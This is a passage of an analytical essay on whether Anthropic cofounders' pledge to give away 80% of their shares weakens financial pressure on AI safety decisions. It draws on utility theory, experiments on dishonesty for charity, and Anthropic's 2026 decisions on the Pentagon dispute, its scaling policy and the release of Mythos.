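In dollars, the pledge cuts the private loss by four fifths. But it also leaves the cofounder with $4 billion instead of $20 billion, and a dollar usually matters more to someone who has fewer of them. Economists describe this with a utility function, which turns wealth into a measure of how much good it does its owner. The standard one is:

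U(W) = W^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or U(W) = ln W when γ = 1

W is the wealth people can spend on themselves, U is the benefit they get from it, and ln is the natural logarithm. γ (gamma) sets how fast extra dollars lose their value. At γ = 0, every extra dollar is worth the same. At γ = 1, doubling someone's wealth halves the value of their next dollar, and at γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter.

The value of one more dollar is the slope of U, which is W^(−γ). A 1% change in the share price changes W by 1%, so its personal pull is 1% of W × W^(−γ), or 1% of W^(1−γ). A cofounder who keeps a fifth of their wealth has W/5 instead of W, which multiplies the personal pull by (1/5)^(1−γ).

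At γ = 1 the exponent is zero and the pledge changes nothing. Losing $0.4 billion out of $4 billion hurts as much as losing $2 billion out of $20 billion, because each is a tenth of what the person has. The pledge multiplies the personal pull by five at γ = 2 and cuts it to about 45% of its original size at γ = 0.5. A cofounder with less to lose therefore feels less pull only if γ is below 1.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, they put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. On those figures, the pledge would leave the personal pull unchanged or increase it. But at γ = 7 it would multiply the pull by more than 15,000, which is not credible, and studies of ordinary consumption are a poor guide to how much people value another billion when they already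 have several. Hammitt (2026) points out that there is no objective way to compare different people's wellbeing, so every method of estimating how the value of income changes needs strong assumptions.

The pull can grow fivefold and still be tiny. At γ = 2, the 10% price fall would matter to a cofounder with $20 billion about as much as losing 6 cents would matter to someone with $100,000 and the same γ. For a cofounder with $4 billion, the equivalent loss is 28 cents. At γ = 1, it is $10,000 in both cases. So the pledge greatly strengthens the personal pull only when γ is high enough that private money has almost stopped mattering to the cofounder.

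### Why the pledge resembles a proportional tax

A government that taxes all wealth at the same rate takes part of every gain and bears the same part of every loss. Froeseth (2026), in *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation*, shows that such a tax is equivalent to the government taking a stake in the investor's portfolio, which reduces the investor's expected wealth and risk by the same factor. The pledge gives such a stake to charity. *Does a wealth tax discourage risky investments?* (2019) explains that a wealth tax is unlikely to change how much risk people take when they invest, a result it credits to a 1969 paper by the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

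With the utility function above, a cofounder choosing between two purely financial gambles would make the same choice with or without the pledge, whatever the value of γ. But in a safety decision, the cofounder weighs money against a risk to other people, and the pledge can change how much the money counts.

A tax only on investment returns works differently. If the government shares losses as fully as gains, the tax makes a risky project less risky for the investor, who may respond by taking on more of it. *Capital income taxation under full loss offset provisions* (Hlouskova and Tsigaris, 2021) traces this basic finding to 1944 work by Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave. The pledge resembles this kind of tax if the cofounder has safe wealth that the pledge doesn't cover.

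Suppose the cofounder also owns $1 billion of government bonds. At γ = 1, the personal pull is proportional to the fraction of private wealth held in Anthropic shares. Without the pledge, that fraction is $20 billion out of $21 billion, or about 0.95. If the cofounder gives away four fifths of the shares and none of the bonds, it falls to $4 billion out of $5 billion, or 0.80, which weakens the personal pull by 16%. If the pledge covers all wealth, as in Amodei's essay, the fraction stays at 0.95.

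The table shows the personal pull after the pledge as a percentage of what it would be without one.

| γ | No other wealth | $1 billion of safe wealth outside the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 41% |
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 500% | 353% |

The cofounders may have much less than $1 billion outside Anthropic. If each had only the roughly $176 million they could have kept after tax from the November sale, the fraction of the pull that remains at γ = 1 would fall from 0.99 to 0.96. Halving the pull would take about $6.7 billion of safe wealth. That much might make a cofounder more willing to delay a profitable model, but by the Domar and Musgrave reasoning it might also make them more willing to risk a release that could go badly.

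### Adding the gifts and the chance that they never happen

So far the calculation assumes the cofounder doesn't care about the $1.6 billion loss to charity. Let v be the value they place on a dollar given away, relative to a dollar kept by someone with $4 billion. At v = 1, they value the two equally. Assume for now that v stays constant however large the gifts are.

At γ = 1, a cofounder who planned to keep everything and didn't care about charity would feel the $2 billion loss as strongly as someone with $4 billion feels a loss of $0.4 billion. Keeping a fifth leaves this personal pull at $0.4 billion, and caring about the gifts adds $1.6 billion × v. The cofounder may also doubt that they will follow through, and the record of the Giving Pledge gives them some reason for doubt. The second column below assumes they are certain to keep their own pledge, and the third assumes a 50% chance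 that they will keep all their wealth instead.

| Value of a given dollar (v) | Pull if the pledge is certain | Pull if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 0.25 | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 1 | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion |

At γ = 1, then, any concern for the gifts makes the total pull stronger than it would be for someone who only wanted the money. Doubt that the pledge will be kept weakens the pull, because it reduces the expected gifts without changing the personal part. A cofounder who secretly planned to keep everything would therefore have less reason to protect the share price than a sincere donor.

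The results change if private money keeps its value as wealth grows. At γ = 0, someone who keeps everything feels the full $2 billion loss, while someone who keeps the pledge feels $0.4 billion plus $1.6 billion × v. The pledge weakens the pull whenever v is below 1, though doubt about whether it will be kept restores some of the pull. The pledge weakens the pull most when γ is low and the person cares little about the size of the gifts but firmly intends to make them. Those conditions are hard to combine, since people who care little about their gifts have less reason to make them.

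If a cofounder had chosen the split freely, they would stop giving when a dollar given was worth as much to them as a dollar kept, so v would equal 1. But seven people settled on the round number of 80% when their stakes were far smaller, so it is weak evidence about v today. Someone who already intended to give would also have felt the charitable pull without announcing a pledge. The table therefore compares people with different attitudes to charity, and can't be used to measure how much the pledge itself changed anyone's incentives.

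### A promise to keep a fixed sum

The cofounders could instead have promised to keep a fixed amount and give away the rest. Suppose one of them promised to keep $4 billion, which is what the 80% pledge leaves at the listing price. After the 10% price fall, the stake would be worth $18 billion and the cofounder would still keep $4 billion, so the personal loss would be zero at every value of γ. The cofounder would lose private wealth only if the price fell by more than 80%, to below about $16.60.

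Both promises give charity $16 billion at $83 a share, but they divide any later change in price differently. At the early December close of $119.68, the 80% pledge would leave the cofounder about $5.8 billion, and the fixed-sum promise would still leave $4 billion.

A pledge to give away part of one's wealth leaves some of the financial pull in place. *Salary or startup?*, an article from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, describes a hypothetical software engineer who plans to give away half of whatever a startup earns him above $10 million. He would still keep 50 cents of every extra dollar above that amount.

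If the cofounder promised to keep only a fixed sum and the price fell so far that the stake was worth less than that sum, the cofounder would personally bear all of any further loss, rather than a fifth of it as under the 80% pledge. Above that point, the promise removes the private motive but leaves the charitable one, because the entire $2 billion loss in the example falls on the gifts. The total pull becomes $2 billion × v, compared with $0.4 billion plus $1.6 billion × v under the 80% pledge at γ = 1. If the cofounder values given and kept dollars equally, both come to $2 billion.

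### Whether donors should care about risk

The assumption that v stays constant comes from an old argument in effective altruism that a tenth vaccine protects another child, while a tenth pair of shoes adds little to one person's life. *Salary or startup?* concludes that a donor can often treat a guaranteed gift of $1,000 as no better than a one in ten chance of giving $10,000. Someone who values gambles only by their average result is risk-neutral.

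The article cites research by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward on American startups with venture capital. The founding teams earned an average of $9.2 million from their shares, though most earned little. Someone with γ = 1 would be as happy with a certain $2 million as with that gamble, someone with γ = 2 would settle for $0.9 million, and a risk-neutral donor would value it at the full $9.2 million.

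Even supporters of the argument attach conditions. *Salary or startup?* limits it to gifts that are small relative to the cause. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called risk neutrality his "knee-jerk response" to how an altruist should invest, but went on to argue in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* that the answer depends on how quickly good opportunities run out, which varies by cause. Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk averse* recommends near-neutrality for donors to large charities that can easily expand, and risk aversion for donors to small, new ones.

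One cofounder has pledged a little over $15 billion at the listing price, which is enough for these limits to apply. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) discusses a choice between $1 billion for certain and a 10% chance of $15 billion. He had endorsed the gamble in earlier podcast notes, but now leaned toward the certain billion. He reasoned that a foundation with $15 billion would supply most of the money in a small field such as reducing long-term risks to humanity, and that its last grants would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as its first.

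In a reply, Misha Yagudin defended the gamble. Preferring the certain billion would imply that the value of extra money falls to roughly a third or less once $15 billion is added, and he doubted it would fall that far. He suggested that AI labs "like Anthropic" might one day want tens of billions for research.

Wiblin also noted that donors tend to gain and lose money together. This is especially true at Anthropic, where a 10% fall in the price would shrink the gifts of all seven cofounders, the employees and the Public Benefit Fund at once. At the listing price, charities would lose about $25 billion in expected donations, and each remaining dollar would probably matter more. These donors therefore have good reason to avoid a reckless gamble with the company, but also to avoid the price fall that a delay might cause.

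The dispute remains open. *Against much financial risk tolerance* argues that effective altruists have recommended more financial risk than the evidence supports. A critic replied in the comments that donors can always help one more person, so their returns diminish more slowly than an individual's. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a wish to avoid risk can itself be a good reason to split money among several charities rather than give it all to the most promising one.

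### Sam Bankman-Fried

Critics of altruistic risk-taking most often cite Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), he estimated that a donor could give away at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for money. He started FTX despite giving it only a 20% chance of success, because the potential earnings were so large. He put the chance that he would give away less than $1 billion at under 10%. FTX filed for bankruptcy nine months after the recording.

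Bankman-Fried gave his most quoted answer in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). The economist Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and asked if he would keep playing. He accepted in principle, with some caveats. Ten rounds would raise the average number of Earths by 22% but leave about one chance in 840 that anything survived. *Flipping out* defends his answer on the grounds that the stakes in this game are everything a person values, not money, but it calls his general attitude to risk "reckless and toxic."

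*A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) suggests that Sam Bankman-Fried's near-indifference to risk may explain his career better than anything else. He once considered a bet that paid 10,000 times the stake but won only 10% of the time. Under a common betting rule, which matches γ = 1, someone with $100,000 would risk $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would risk about $50,000 because his own utility was "closer to linear," meaning a γ near 0. Haghani and White argue that anyone who invests this way will almost surely go broke.

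Much of this does not apply to the cofounders. FTX used its customers' money for risky investments, whereas the cofounders own the shares in the example. A delayed release would cost them a tenth of a fortune rather than put all of it at risk on one bet. A promise to give away 80% also doesn't indicate how much risk a person will accept, while Bankman-Fried described his own appetite for risk in public. It is also unclear whether his philosophy caused the fraud. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), though critical of effective altruism, calls it a bit unfair to hold the movement directly responsible.

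His case still shows that planning to give away a fortune doesn't necessarily make someone careful about how they grow it. Wiblin draws another lesson that applies to AI, which is that a gamble can leave the world worse off than if the donor had done nothing. FTX's customers bore losses they had never agreed to risk, and a dangerous model could similarly harm people who own no Anthropic shares and will never receive any of the gifts.

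### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only money that cofounders can spend or give. A cofounder who cares about their place on a list of billionaires may respond to the whole $20 billion despite the pledge, because such lists usually count shares until their owner gives them away.

The assumption of a 10% price fall is also too simple. Because of the lockup, a fall that reversed within months would cost the cofounders and their charities little. A rushed release could also lower the price if the model caused harm and customers or regulators reacted. Either possibility would reduce the financial cost of waiting, and the second could make waiting more profitable than rushing.

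The largest omission is how bad the cofounder considers the harm itself. Suppose they consider it as bad as losing $40 billion, in the units of the second table. A cofounder with a pull of $0.4 billion should then delay the release if waiting would remove more than a 1% chance of that harm. With a pull of $2 billion, the threshold is 5%. If they consider the harm ten times worse, the thresholds fall to 0.1% and 0.5%, so their view of the harm can matter more than anything in the pledge.

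Money can change the decision only when the cofounder is unsure how risky the model is. A cofounder who was sure it was dangerous would delay it at any of these values, and one who was sure it was safe would release it even without shares. The calculation also assumes that money doesn't affect how the cofounder estimates the risk.

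## What experiments and studies of executives show

Psychologists and economists have often tested whether people cheat less when someone else gets the money, though nobody has run an experiment on AI executives with billions of dollars at stake. In a typical experiment, participants roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. The researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied. But if 30% of a large group report a six, some of them almost certainly lied, because a fair die lands on six about 17% of the time.

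Most people lie less than they could, even when lying would earn them money. *Lying behavior when payoffs are shared with charity* (Chua, Chang and Riambau, 2022) cites an analysis of 90 experiments in which participants gave up about three quarters of the money they could have made by lying.

### Cheating that also helps someone else

Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, asked about 260 people to unscramble nine words online. They were paid for a word only if they had solved all the earlier ones, and the third word's only solution was "taguan," a flying squirrel almost nobody has heard of. When participants earned $2 a word for themselves, 22% claimed to have solved it. When they and a stranger each got $1, 37% claimed it, even though they gained half as much by cheating. The figure was 43% when a friend got the other dollar, and 16% when a stranger got the full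 $2.

Wiltermuth argues that sharing the money makes cheating easier to excuse. Participants did not seem to value other people's money above their own. On average, they said they would rather have an extra dollar themselves than see a friend get it, and they cheated least when only a stranger gained. But they rated cheating as slightly less unethical if it also helped someone else. In another of the four studies, giving a stranger a third of the money raised cheating from 29% to 44%. The rate was only 32% when participants believed the stranger was prejudiced against racial minorities.

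If the cofounders think in a similar way, the pledge could make it easier for them to excuse a risky release than if they kept all the money. But these results are shaky. In each of the four studies, the difference between cheating for oneself and cheating for a gain shared with strangers had a p-value of 0.04 or 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference, and psychologists usually accept anything up to 0.05. A strong effect would probably have produced at least one clearer result.

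Other researchers have had mixed results. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, a review in the journal *Games*, lists several studies in which people were more willing to tell a lie that also helped someone else, and several in which they were not.

One supporting study, by Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely in 2013, needs particular caution. A journal retracted a different paper by Gino, Ariely and others because it contained fabricated data, and Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino and Ariely both deny fabricating data. Other teams' experiments are safer to rely on, though none of this proves that the 2013 results are wrong.

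### When charity gets the money

In *Drawing the line somewhere* (2012), Lewis, Bardis and colleagues had 94 students at the University of Bath roll a die for Cancer Research UK, which received between 10p and 60p depending on the number they reported. The researchers estimated that 9% lied about rolling a six, compared with 2.5% in an earlier experiment whose participants kept the money. But they had no comparison group of their own, and the earlier experiment paid up to $6, so the students may have felt freer to lie because the sums were smaller.

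Chua and colleagues ran a similar test in Singapore with 524 people, some of whom played for themselves. Among those playing only for charity, 24.5% reported a six, the same as in Bath. But 32% of those who kept the money reported a six, which suggests that people lie less for charity than for themselves.

Three more groups in Singapore split the money with a charity of their choice. The table gives the estimated percentage of people who lied among those who had a reason to.

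| Kept by the participant | Given to charity | Estimated to have lied |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 29% |
| 0% | 100% | 10% |

Of these experiments, this one most resembles the pledge. A cofounder who honors the pledge keeps a fifth, which is between the half and the tenth that two of the groups kept. People in those two groups lied about as often as people who kept everything, and lying fell only when participants kept nothing. With about 100 people in each group, every estimate could be off by roughly 14 percentage points either way, so the differences among the first four rows mean little and the drop in the last row is uncertain. If the pattern is real, though, cutting someone's private gain by four fifths reduces lying much less than removing it.

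A German coin-toss experiment with 210 people is more favorable to the pledge. Each participant could win €5 and had to split it with a stranger in a set ratio. The experimenters doubled the stranger's part. Cheating generally rose as the participant's own share grew. It peaked at an estimated 35% when participants kept four of the five euros, then fell to 25% when they kept all five and could no longer justify cheating as helping someone else. If that pattern holds, someone who keeps a fifth of a gain would cheat less than someone who keeps four fifths.

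*Cheating to benefit others?* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people cheated when they kept all the money and when they kept none. In the first study, 775 people in Germany could earn €5 by claiming that two coin tosses had both gone their way. An estimated 36% were dishonest when they kept the money and 31% when a children's charity received it, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, 737 people in Britain could earn £4, and an estimated 47% were dishonest when they kept the money, 39% when it went to someone below the poverty line, and 31% when it went to someone on an average income.

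So even people with no private stake often lied, and they may have lied more when the recipient needed the money more. In another experiment, participants prompted to feel compassion told more lies that earned money for a charity, but no more lies that earned money for themselves. This casts doubt on the idea that giving the money away makes a decision safe, because the donors who care most about the recipients may be the most tempted.

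The participants in Germany and Britain also filled in a personality questionnaire. Those who scored higher on "Honesty-Humility," a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, generally lied less, whoever got the money. In the British study, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 37% lower odds of lying. This finding gives some support to people who trust the cofounders' character more than any financial arrangement, though nobody knows how the seven would score.

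### Charitable bonuses and lying in groups

Under the pledge, the money for charity comes out of a cofounder's own stake. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is closer to a bonus, since a higher share price enriches both the Fund and the cofounders. Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of bonus on 144 people in Hungary, mostly students, in *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

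Each participant played 20 rounds with a partner, actually a computer program, and won money by reporting the same die roll as the partner. For half the participants, each win also earned 300 forints (less than a euro) for a charity they had chosen. An honest player would match the partner about 3.3 times on average. Participants without the charity reported about four matches on average, which was not clearly more than chance, while those with the charity reported between five and six. The difference was clear only when the partner also seemed to be cheating, and each version of the game had just 36 players, so the result needs repeating with more people.

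The cofounders also make some decisions together. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments with 10,923 people in which groups could lie for a shared gain. Groups lied more when the sums were larger, and less when their lies hurt someone outside the group. In games with several rounds, people lied more if their partners did, and lying increased as the game went on. The analysis includes one of the experiments by Gino and her coauthors, which supplied only 65 of the participants.

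The effect of harm to outsiders is encouraging, because a dangerous model could hurt many people. But in such experiments a lie typically takes money from a known victim, such as a charity. A cofounder who releases a model after too little testing will probably harm nobody, and so can hope that the release will be harmless.

All these figures may also be somewhat inflated. Researchers who pooled 565 experiments on dishonesty found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost every measure, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

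### Bias without lying

People in dice experiments know when they are lying, but a cofounder reading ambiguous test results could be sincere and still favor the interpretation that benefits them financially.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested something closer to this in 1995. They gave pairs of students the file on a real accident lawsuit, assigned one to the plaintiff's side and one to the defendant's, and offered money for accurately predicting what a judge would award. Students on the plaintiff's side predicted much larger awards. The gap was far smaller when students learned their side only after reading the file, so knowing their side apparently biased how they interpreted the evidence.

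The experiment is troubling for AI safety because paying people for accuracy did not remove the bias. Even someone with every reason to be accurate can slant their reading of the evidence. The cofounders always know what they own before they read a safety report. Their pledge reduces how much of it they will keep, but it doesn't change which conclusion would raise the share price.

### Whether a good deed loosens later restraint

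Some psychologists think that doing something good can make people feel entitled to behave worse afterward, an effect they call moral licensing. In a 2001 paper, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had just had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job suited a man better. A promise might have the same effect, and most of the giving the cofounders have pledged is still to come. Jessica Cascio and Ashby Plant reported in 2015 that people who expected to do a good deed later, such as giving blood, made more prejudiced choices in the meantime.

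The evidence for moral licensing has weakened under closer study. In 2015, Irene Blanken and her colleagues combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalyzed that work in 2019 and corrected for publication bias in two ways. One correction reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other eliminated it.

Blanken and her colleagues also repeated a 2009 experiment three times without reproducing its result. In the original experiment, people who wrote a story about themselves using words like "generous" then offered less to charity than people who had used unflattering words.

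Announcing the pledge may therefore have made a cofounder feel freer to take risks, but there is little reason to expect it. These experiments mostly measure what people do within minutes of a small good deed, while the cofounders will make safety decisions for years after their promise. Some research on commitment suggests the opposite effect, since people who make a public promise often try to act consistently with it. But the cofounders could keep their promise just by giving money, so even a strong wish to be consistent might not affect how they test a model.

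### What happens when people disclose a conflict

Anthropic has published the cofounders' holdings, and Holden Karnofsky has openly discussed his wife's. Disclosure ought to help outsiders discount what an interested person tells them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 with jars of coins.

Participants acting as advisers examined the jars closely, then advised others who had seen them only briefly and from a distance. The people they advised earned more for accurately estimating what a jar held. Advisers who also earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested an average of $20.16 if the other person did not know this, and $24.16 if the other person did.

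Disclosure made the advice worse, perhaps because the advisers felt it was acceptable to take advantage of listeners who had been warned, or because they expected listeners to discount the advice and exaggerated to compensate. Listeners did discount the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration.

Later experiments found that disclosure can reduce conflicts of interest and bias. In 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid one if they knew they would have to disclose it. In other work, Sah found that disclosure made advisers less biased in settings with a strong norm of putting clients first. The effect seems to depend on whether people treat disclosure as permission or as a reminder of their duty.

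The lockup prevents the cofounders from quickly getting rid of their conflict of interest, so for now they resemble the advisers in the jar experiment more than those who had a choice. Once they can give their shares away, publicity about what they still own could push them to do it. The pledge may also confuse outsiders about how much to discount what the cofounders say. Someone who hears "80% to charity" might assume that four fifths of the conflict is gone, even though the cofounders still own nearly all their shares.

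### Option pay and product recalls

Studies of executives involve real money and real harm, but they usually cannot prove causation. In one of the most relevant, published in 2015, Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak followed several hundred American chief executives. They found that companies that paid a larger share of the chief executive's compensation in stock options were more likely to recall products for safety reasons, and had more recalls.

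A plausible reason is that options reward risk. The holder gains when the share price rises above a fixed level but loses nothing more when it falls further below that level. A chief executive with many options might cut testing to launch a product sooner, because they would make a lot of money if it succeeded and lose little if it failed.

The study has limits even for ordinary companies. A board that wants fast growth may both pay executives in options and rush products out, in which case the options did not cause the recalls. A recall can also be a sign of care, because a company has to notice a fault and act on it.

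The finding applies only weakly to Anthropic's cofounders. Options that they could exercise by late November made up less than 1% of the holdings in the September ownership table. The rest is almost entirely shares, whose owners lose money in a disaster as well as gain from a success. Wowak and his coauthors also found a weaker link among chief executives who founded their companies. The study is better evidence that the form of an executive's pay can affect public safety than that a founder's large shareholding does.

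### Executives who give away their own company's shares

The timing of executives' stock gifts suggests that giving shares away does not end a donor's interest in their price. In a 2009 paper, David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, examined large gifts of stock by chairmen and chief executives of American public companies. He found that they often gave just before the share price fell sharply. The pattern was stronger when the shares went to the executive's own family foundation.

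The date of a gift matters because the tax deduction is based on the share price that day. Suppose a chief executive gives $100 million of shares to charity and the price falls 20% a month later. The executive can still deduct $100 million, which at the top federal income tax rate of 37% is worth up to $37 million. Waiting a month would have cut that to $29.6 million. If the charity has not sold the shares, it has only $80 million left to spend.

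An executive who knows bad news is coming can time a gift well by making it before the public finds out. An executive can also wait until the price has fallen and then backdate the gift to a day when the price was higher. Yermack found signs of backdating, including suspiciously good timing among gifts that were reported late. Because backdating requires no inside knowledge, the price pattern alone is not enough to determine how many donors used inside information.

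Sureyya Burcu Avci, Cindy Schipani, Nejat Seyhun and Andrew Verstein extended this work in *Insider Giving* (2021), using records of gifts since 1986. They found that share prices rose about 6% more than expected in the year before a large shareholder's gift and fell about 4% more than expected in the year after. They argued that luck could not explain this timing and that both inside information and backdating played a part.

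These donors plainly still cared about the share price on the day of the gift, though the studies are less clear about whether they cared for the charity's sake. Giving at a peak can help a charity that sells immediately, but Yermack found that family foundations tended to hold the donated shares for long periods, which let the executives keep voting them. Dario Amodei also votes the shares he has moved to donor-advised funds, although nothing suggests that he timed those gifts.

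Anthropic's cofounders have less to gain from this kind of timing. Because of the yearly limits on deductions, a higher share price on the day of a very large gift may not reduce their taxes. Backdating has also become harder since 2023, when executives were first required to report gifts within two days. Before that, they could wait until after the end of the company's financial year.

But a gift still gives the donor a reason to care about the share price at a particular time. A cofounder who planned to give $5 billion of shares in June 2027 to a charity that would sell them over the summer would have reason to hope that no worrying test result became public before the autumn. Keeping the pledge through many small gifts rather than a few very large ones would spread that pressure over more dates.

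### From a few dollars to $20 billion

Participants in Wiltermuth's word experiment could earn at most $18, by claiming to have solved all nine words. He noted that the effect of sharing might differ with $5,000 at stake and that testing this would be extremely expensive. A 10% fall in Anthropic's listing price would cost each cofounder about $2 billion on paper. Leib and colleagues found that groups lie more for larger sums, which suggests that small experiments may understate the temptation, but the sums in their data were far smaller than $2 billion.

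Other differences make outright lying less likely at Anthropic. Dozens of people see a model's test results, some of them could resign and speak publicly, and false statements to investors can lead to lawsuits. A student who misreports a die roll faces none of these risks. But these safeguards work much better against false numbers than against optimistic readings of true ones, and the lawsuit experiment suggests that people can slip into such readings without noticing.

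Ordinary companies are also an imperfect guide because they recall products often enough for researchers to compare hundreds of chief executives, while an AI company could take too much risk for years without a disaster. Its leaders and outsiders would then lack the feedback that a recall provides.

All of these studies also measure averages. Even in the groups that lied most, about half the participants appear to have been honest, and the cofounders are seven unusual people who chose one another. Their past actions when caution was expensive are better evidence about them than the behavior of students in dice experiments.

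## What Anthropic's decisions show when safety cost money

In 2026 Anthropic made several decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted, or seemed to. The three positions on the pledge predict different behavior. If the pledge makes the cofounders care less about Anthropic's valuation, they would accept real losses for safety, even when no competitor does the same. If they care about the valuation as much as before, they would be careful when caution costs little or helps the share price, and loosen their rules when it becomes expensive. If control and rivalry matter more to them than money, they would tolerate lost sales and resist outsiders who try to dictate terms, but refuse any precaution that would let a competitor overtake them.

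The table gives the most recent valuation at the time of each decision. The last row uses $78 a share, the top of the price range Anthropic had just announced.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Valuation | One cofounder's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Drop the commitment to pause alone | $380 billion | $5.3 billion |
| February 26 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | $380 billion | $5.3 billion |
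| April 7 | Limit access to the Mythos model | $380 billion | $5.3 billion |
| September | Propose an industry-wide slowdown | $965 billion | $13.5 billion |
| November 10 | Tell investors that a safety threshold had been met | $1.4 trillion | $19 billion |

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its contracts had never covered two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful purposes." Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use, according to Fortune (2026), but also that no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions. He threatened to end the partnership and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by that Friday, according to Common Dreams.

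Dario Amodei refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He argued that mass surveillance would undermine democratic values and that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and the Pentagon applied the supply-chain-risk label, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors in their Pentagon work. Amodei announced the refusal as chief executive, and it is not public whether the other cofounders or the board voted on it.

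The contract was small, at about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but the threat was much larger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth initially announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power. The formal designation was narrower, but in March Anthropic's finance chief still told a court that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

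Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Several employees publicly praised Amodei, and within days Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Three months later investors valued the company at $965 billion. Rapid sales growth explains far more of the increase in its valuation than the dispute does, but the refusal clearly did not deter investors.

Amodei's refusal is the best evidence from 2026 that the cofounders will risk money for a principle. When he refused, he could not know how broadly the government would apply its threat, and the worst outcome could have crippled the company. If Anthropic's valuation still influenced him after the pledge, he would have been expected to seek a compromise, or to refuse only if he thought that losing staff and customers by giving in would hurt the company more financially. A desire to keep control could also explain why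 a founder would reject terms imposed from outside. Rivalry alone would have favored accepting, because OpenAI was ready to take the work and announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

Anthropic has kept to its position. In a follow-up statement, it repeated that its only concerns were the two exceptions, and Amodei apologized for an internal post about the dispute. The company also sued the government. In August a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second, which rests on a different law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A company that cared only about a smooth path to a listing would not choose seven months of litigation against the government.

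But the dispute was about what a customer could do with existing models. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and still train its next model at full speed, so the case is weak evidence about whether the cofounders would slow down.

### The end of the promise to pause

On February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not get the required safeguards ready in time. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has a significant lead over its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe, but it makes no such promise if a competitor is level or ahead.

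The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Kaplan, the cofounder who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead.

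The earlier rules required the board, which includes both Amodeis, to approve the change. Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, led work on the new version while their household held about $5.3 billion of the company's shares. The revision closely fits his view that a pause is worth making only if it achieves something. He may well have held that view without the shares, but an outsider can't check.

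The February revision brought in no money at the time, because no model was being held back by a pause. But it removed the risk of a very large loss later, and it came twelve days after investors had put $30 billion into the company. The old promise was also weaker than critics sometimes suggest, since the 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. The new version added regular public risk reports, some with outside review, which have since caused the company some embarrassment.

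The revision counts against the view that the pledge protects safety decisions. If it did, the cofounders might have kept the promise to pause, since the financial cost would fall mostly on money they planned to give away. Instead, the company dropped that promise a month after the pledge became widely known. This was the expected result under both other positions, because a pause would hurt the share price and let rivals catch up. The wording slightly favors the rivalry explanation, because the remaining promise to delay depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors. But a promise that applies only when the company has a comfortable lead would also cost it the least money.

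### Limited access to Mythos

Anthropic came closest to giving up sales of a leading model in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to sell it to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it to about 50 companies and organizations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

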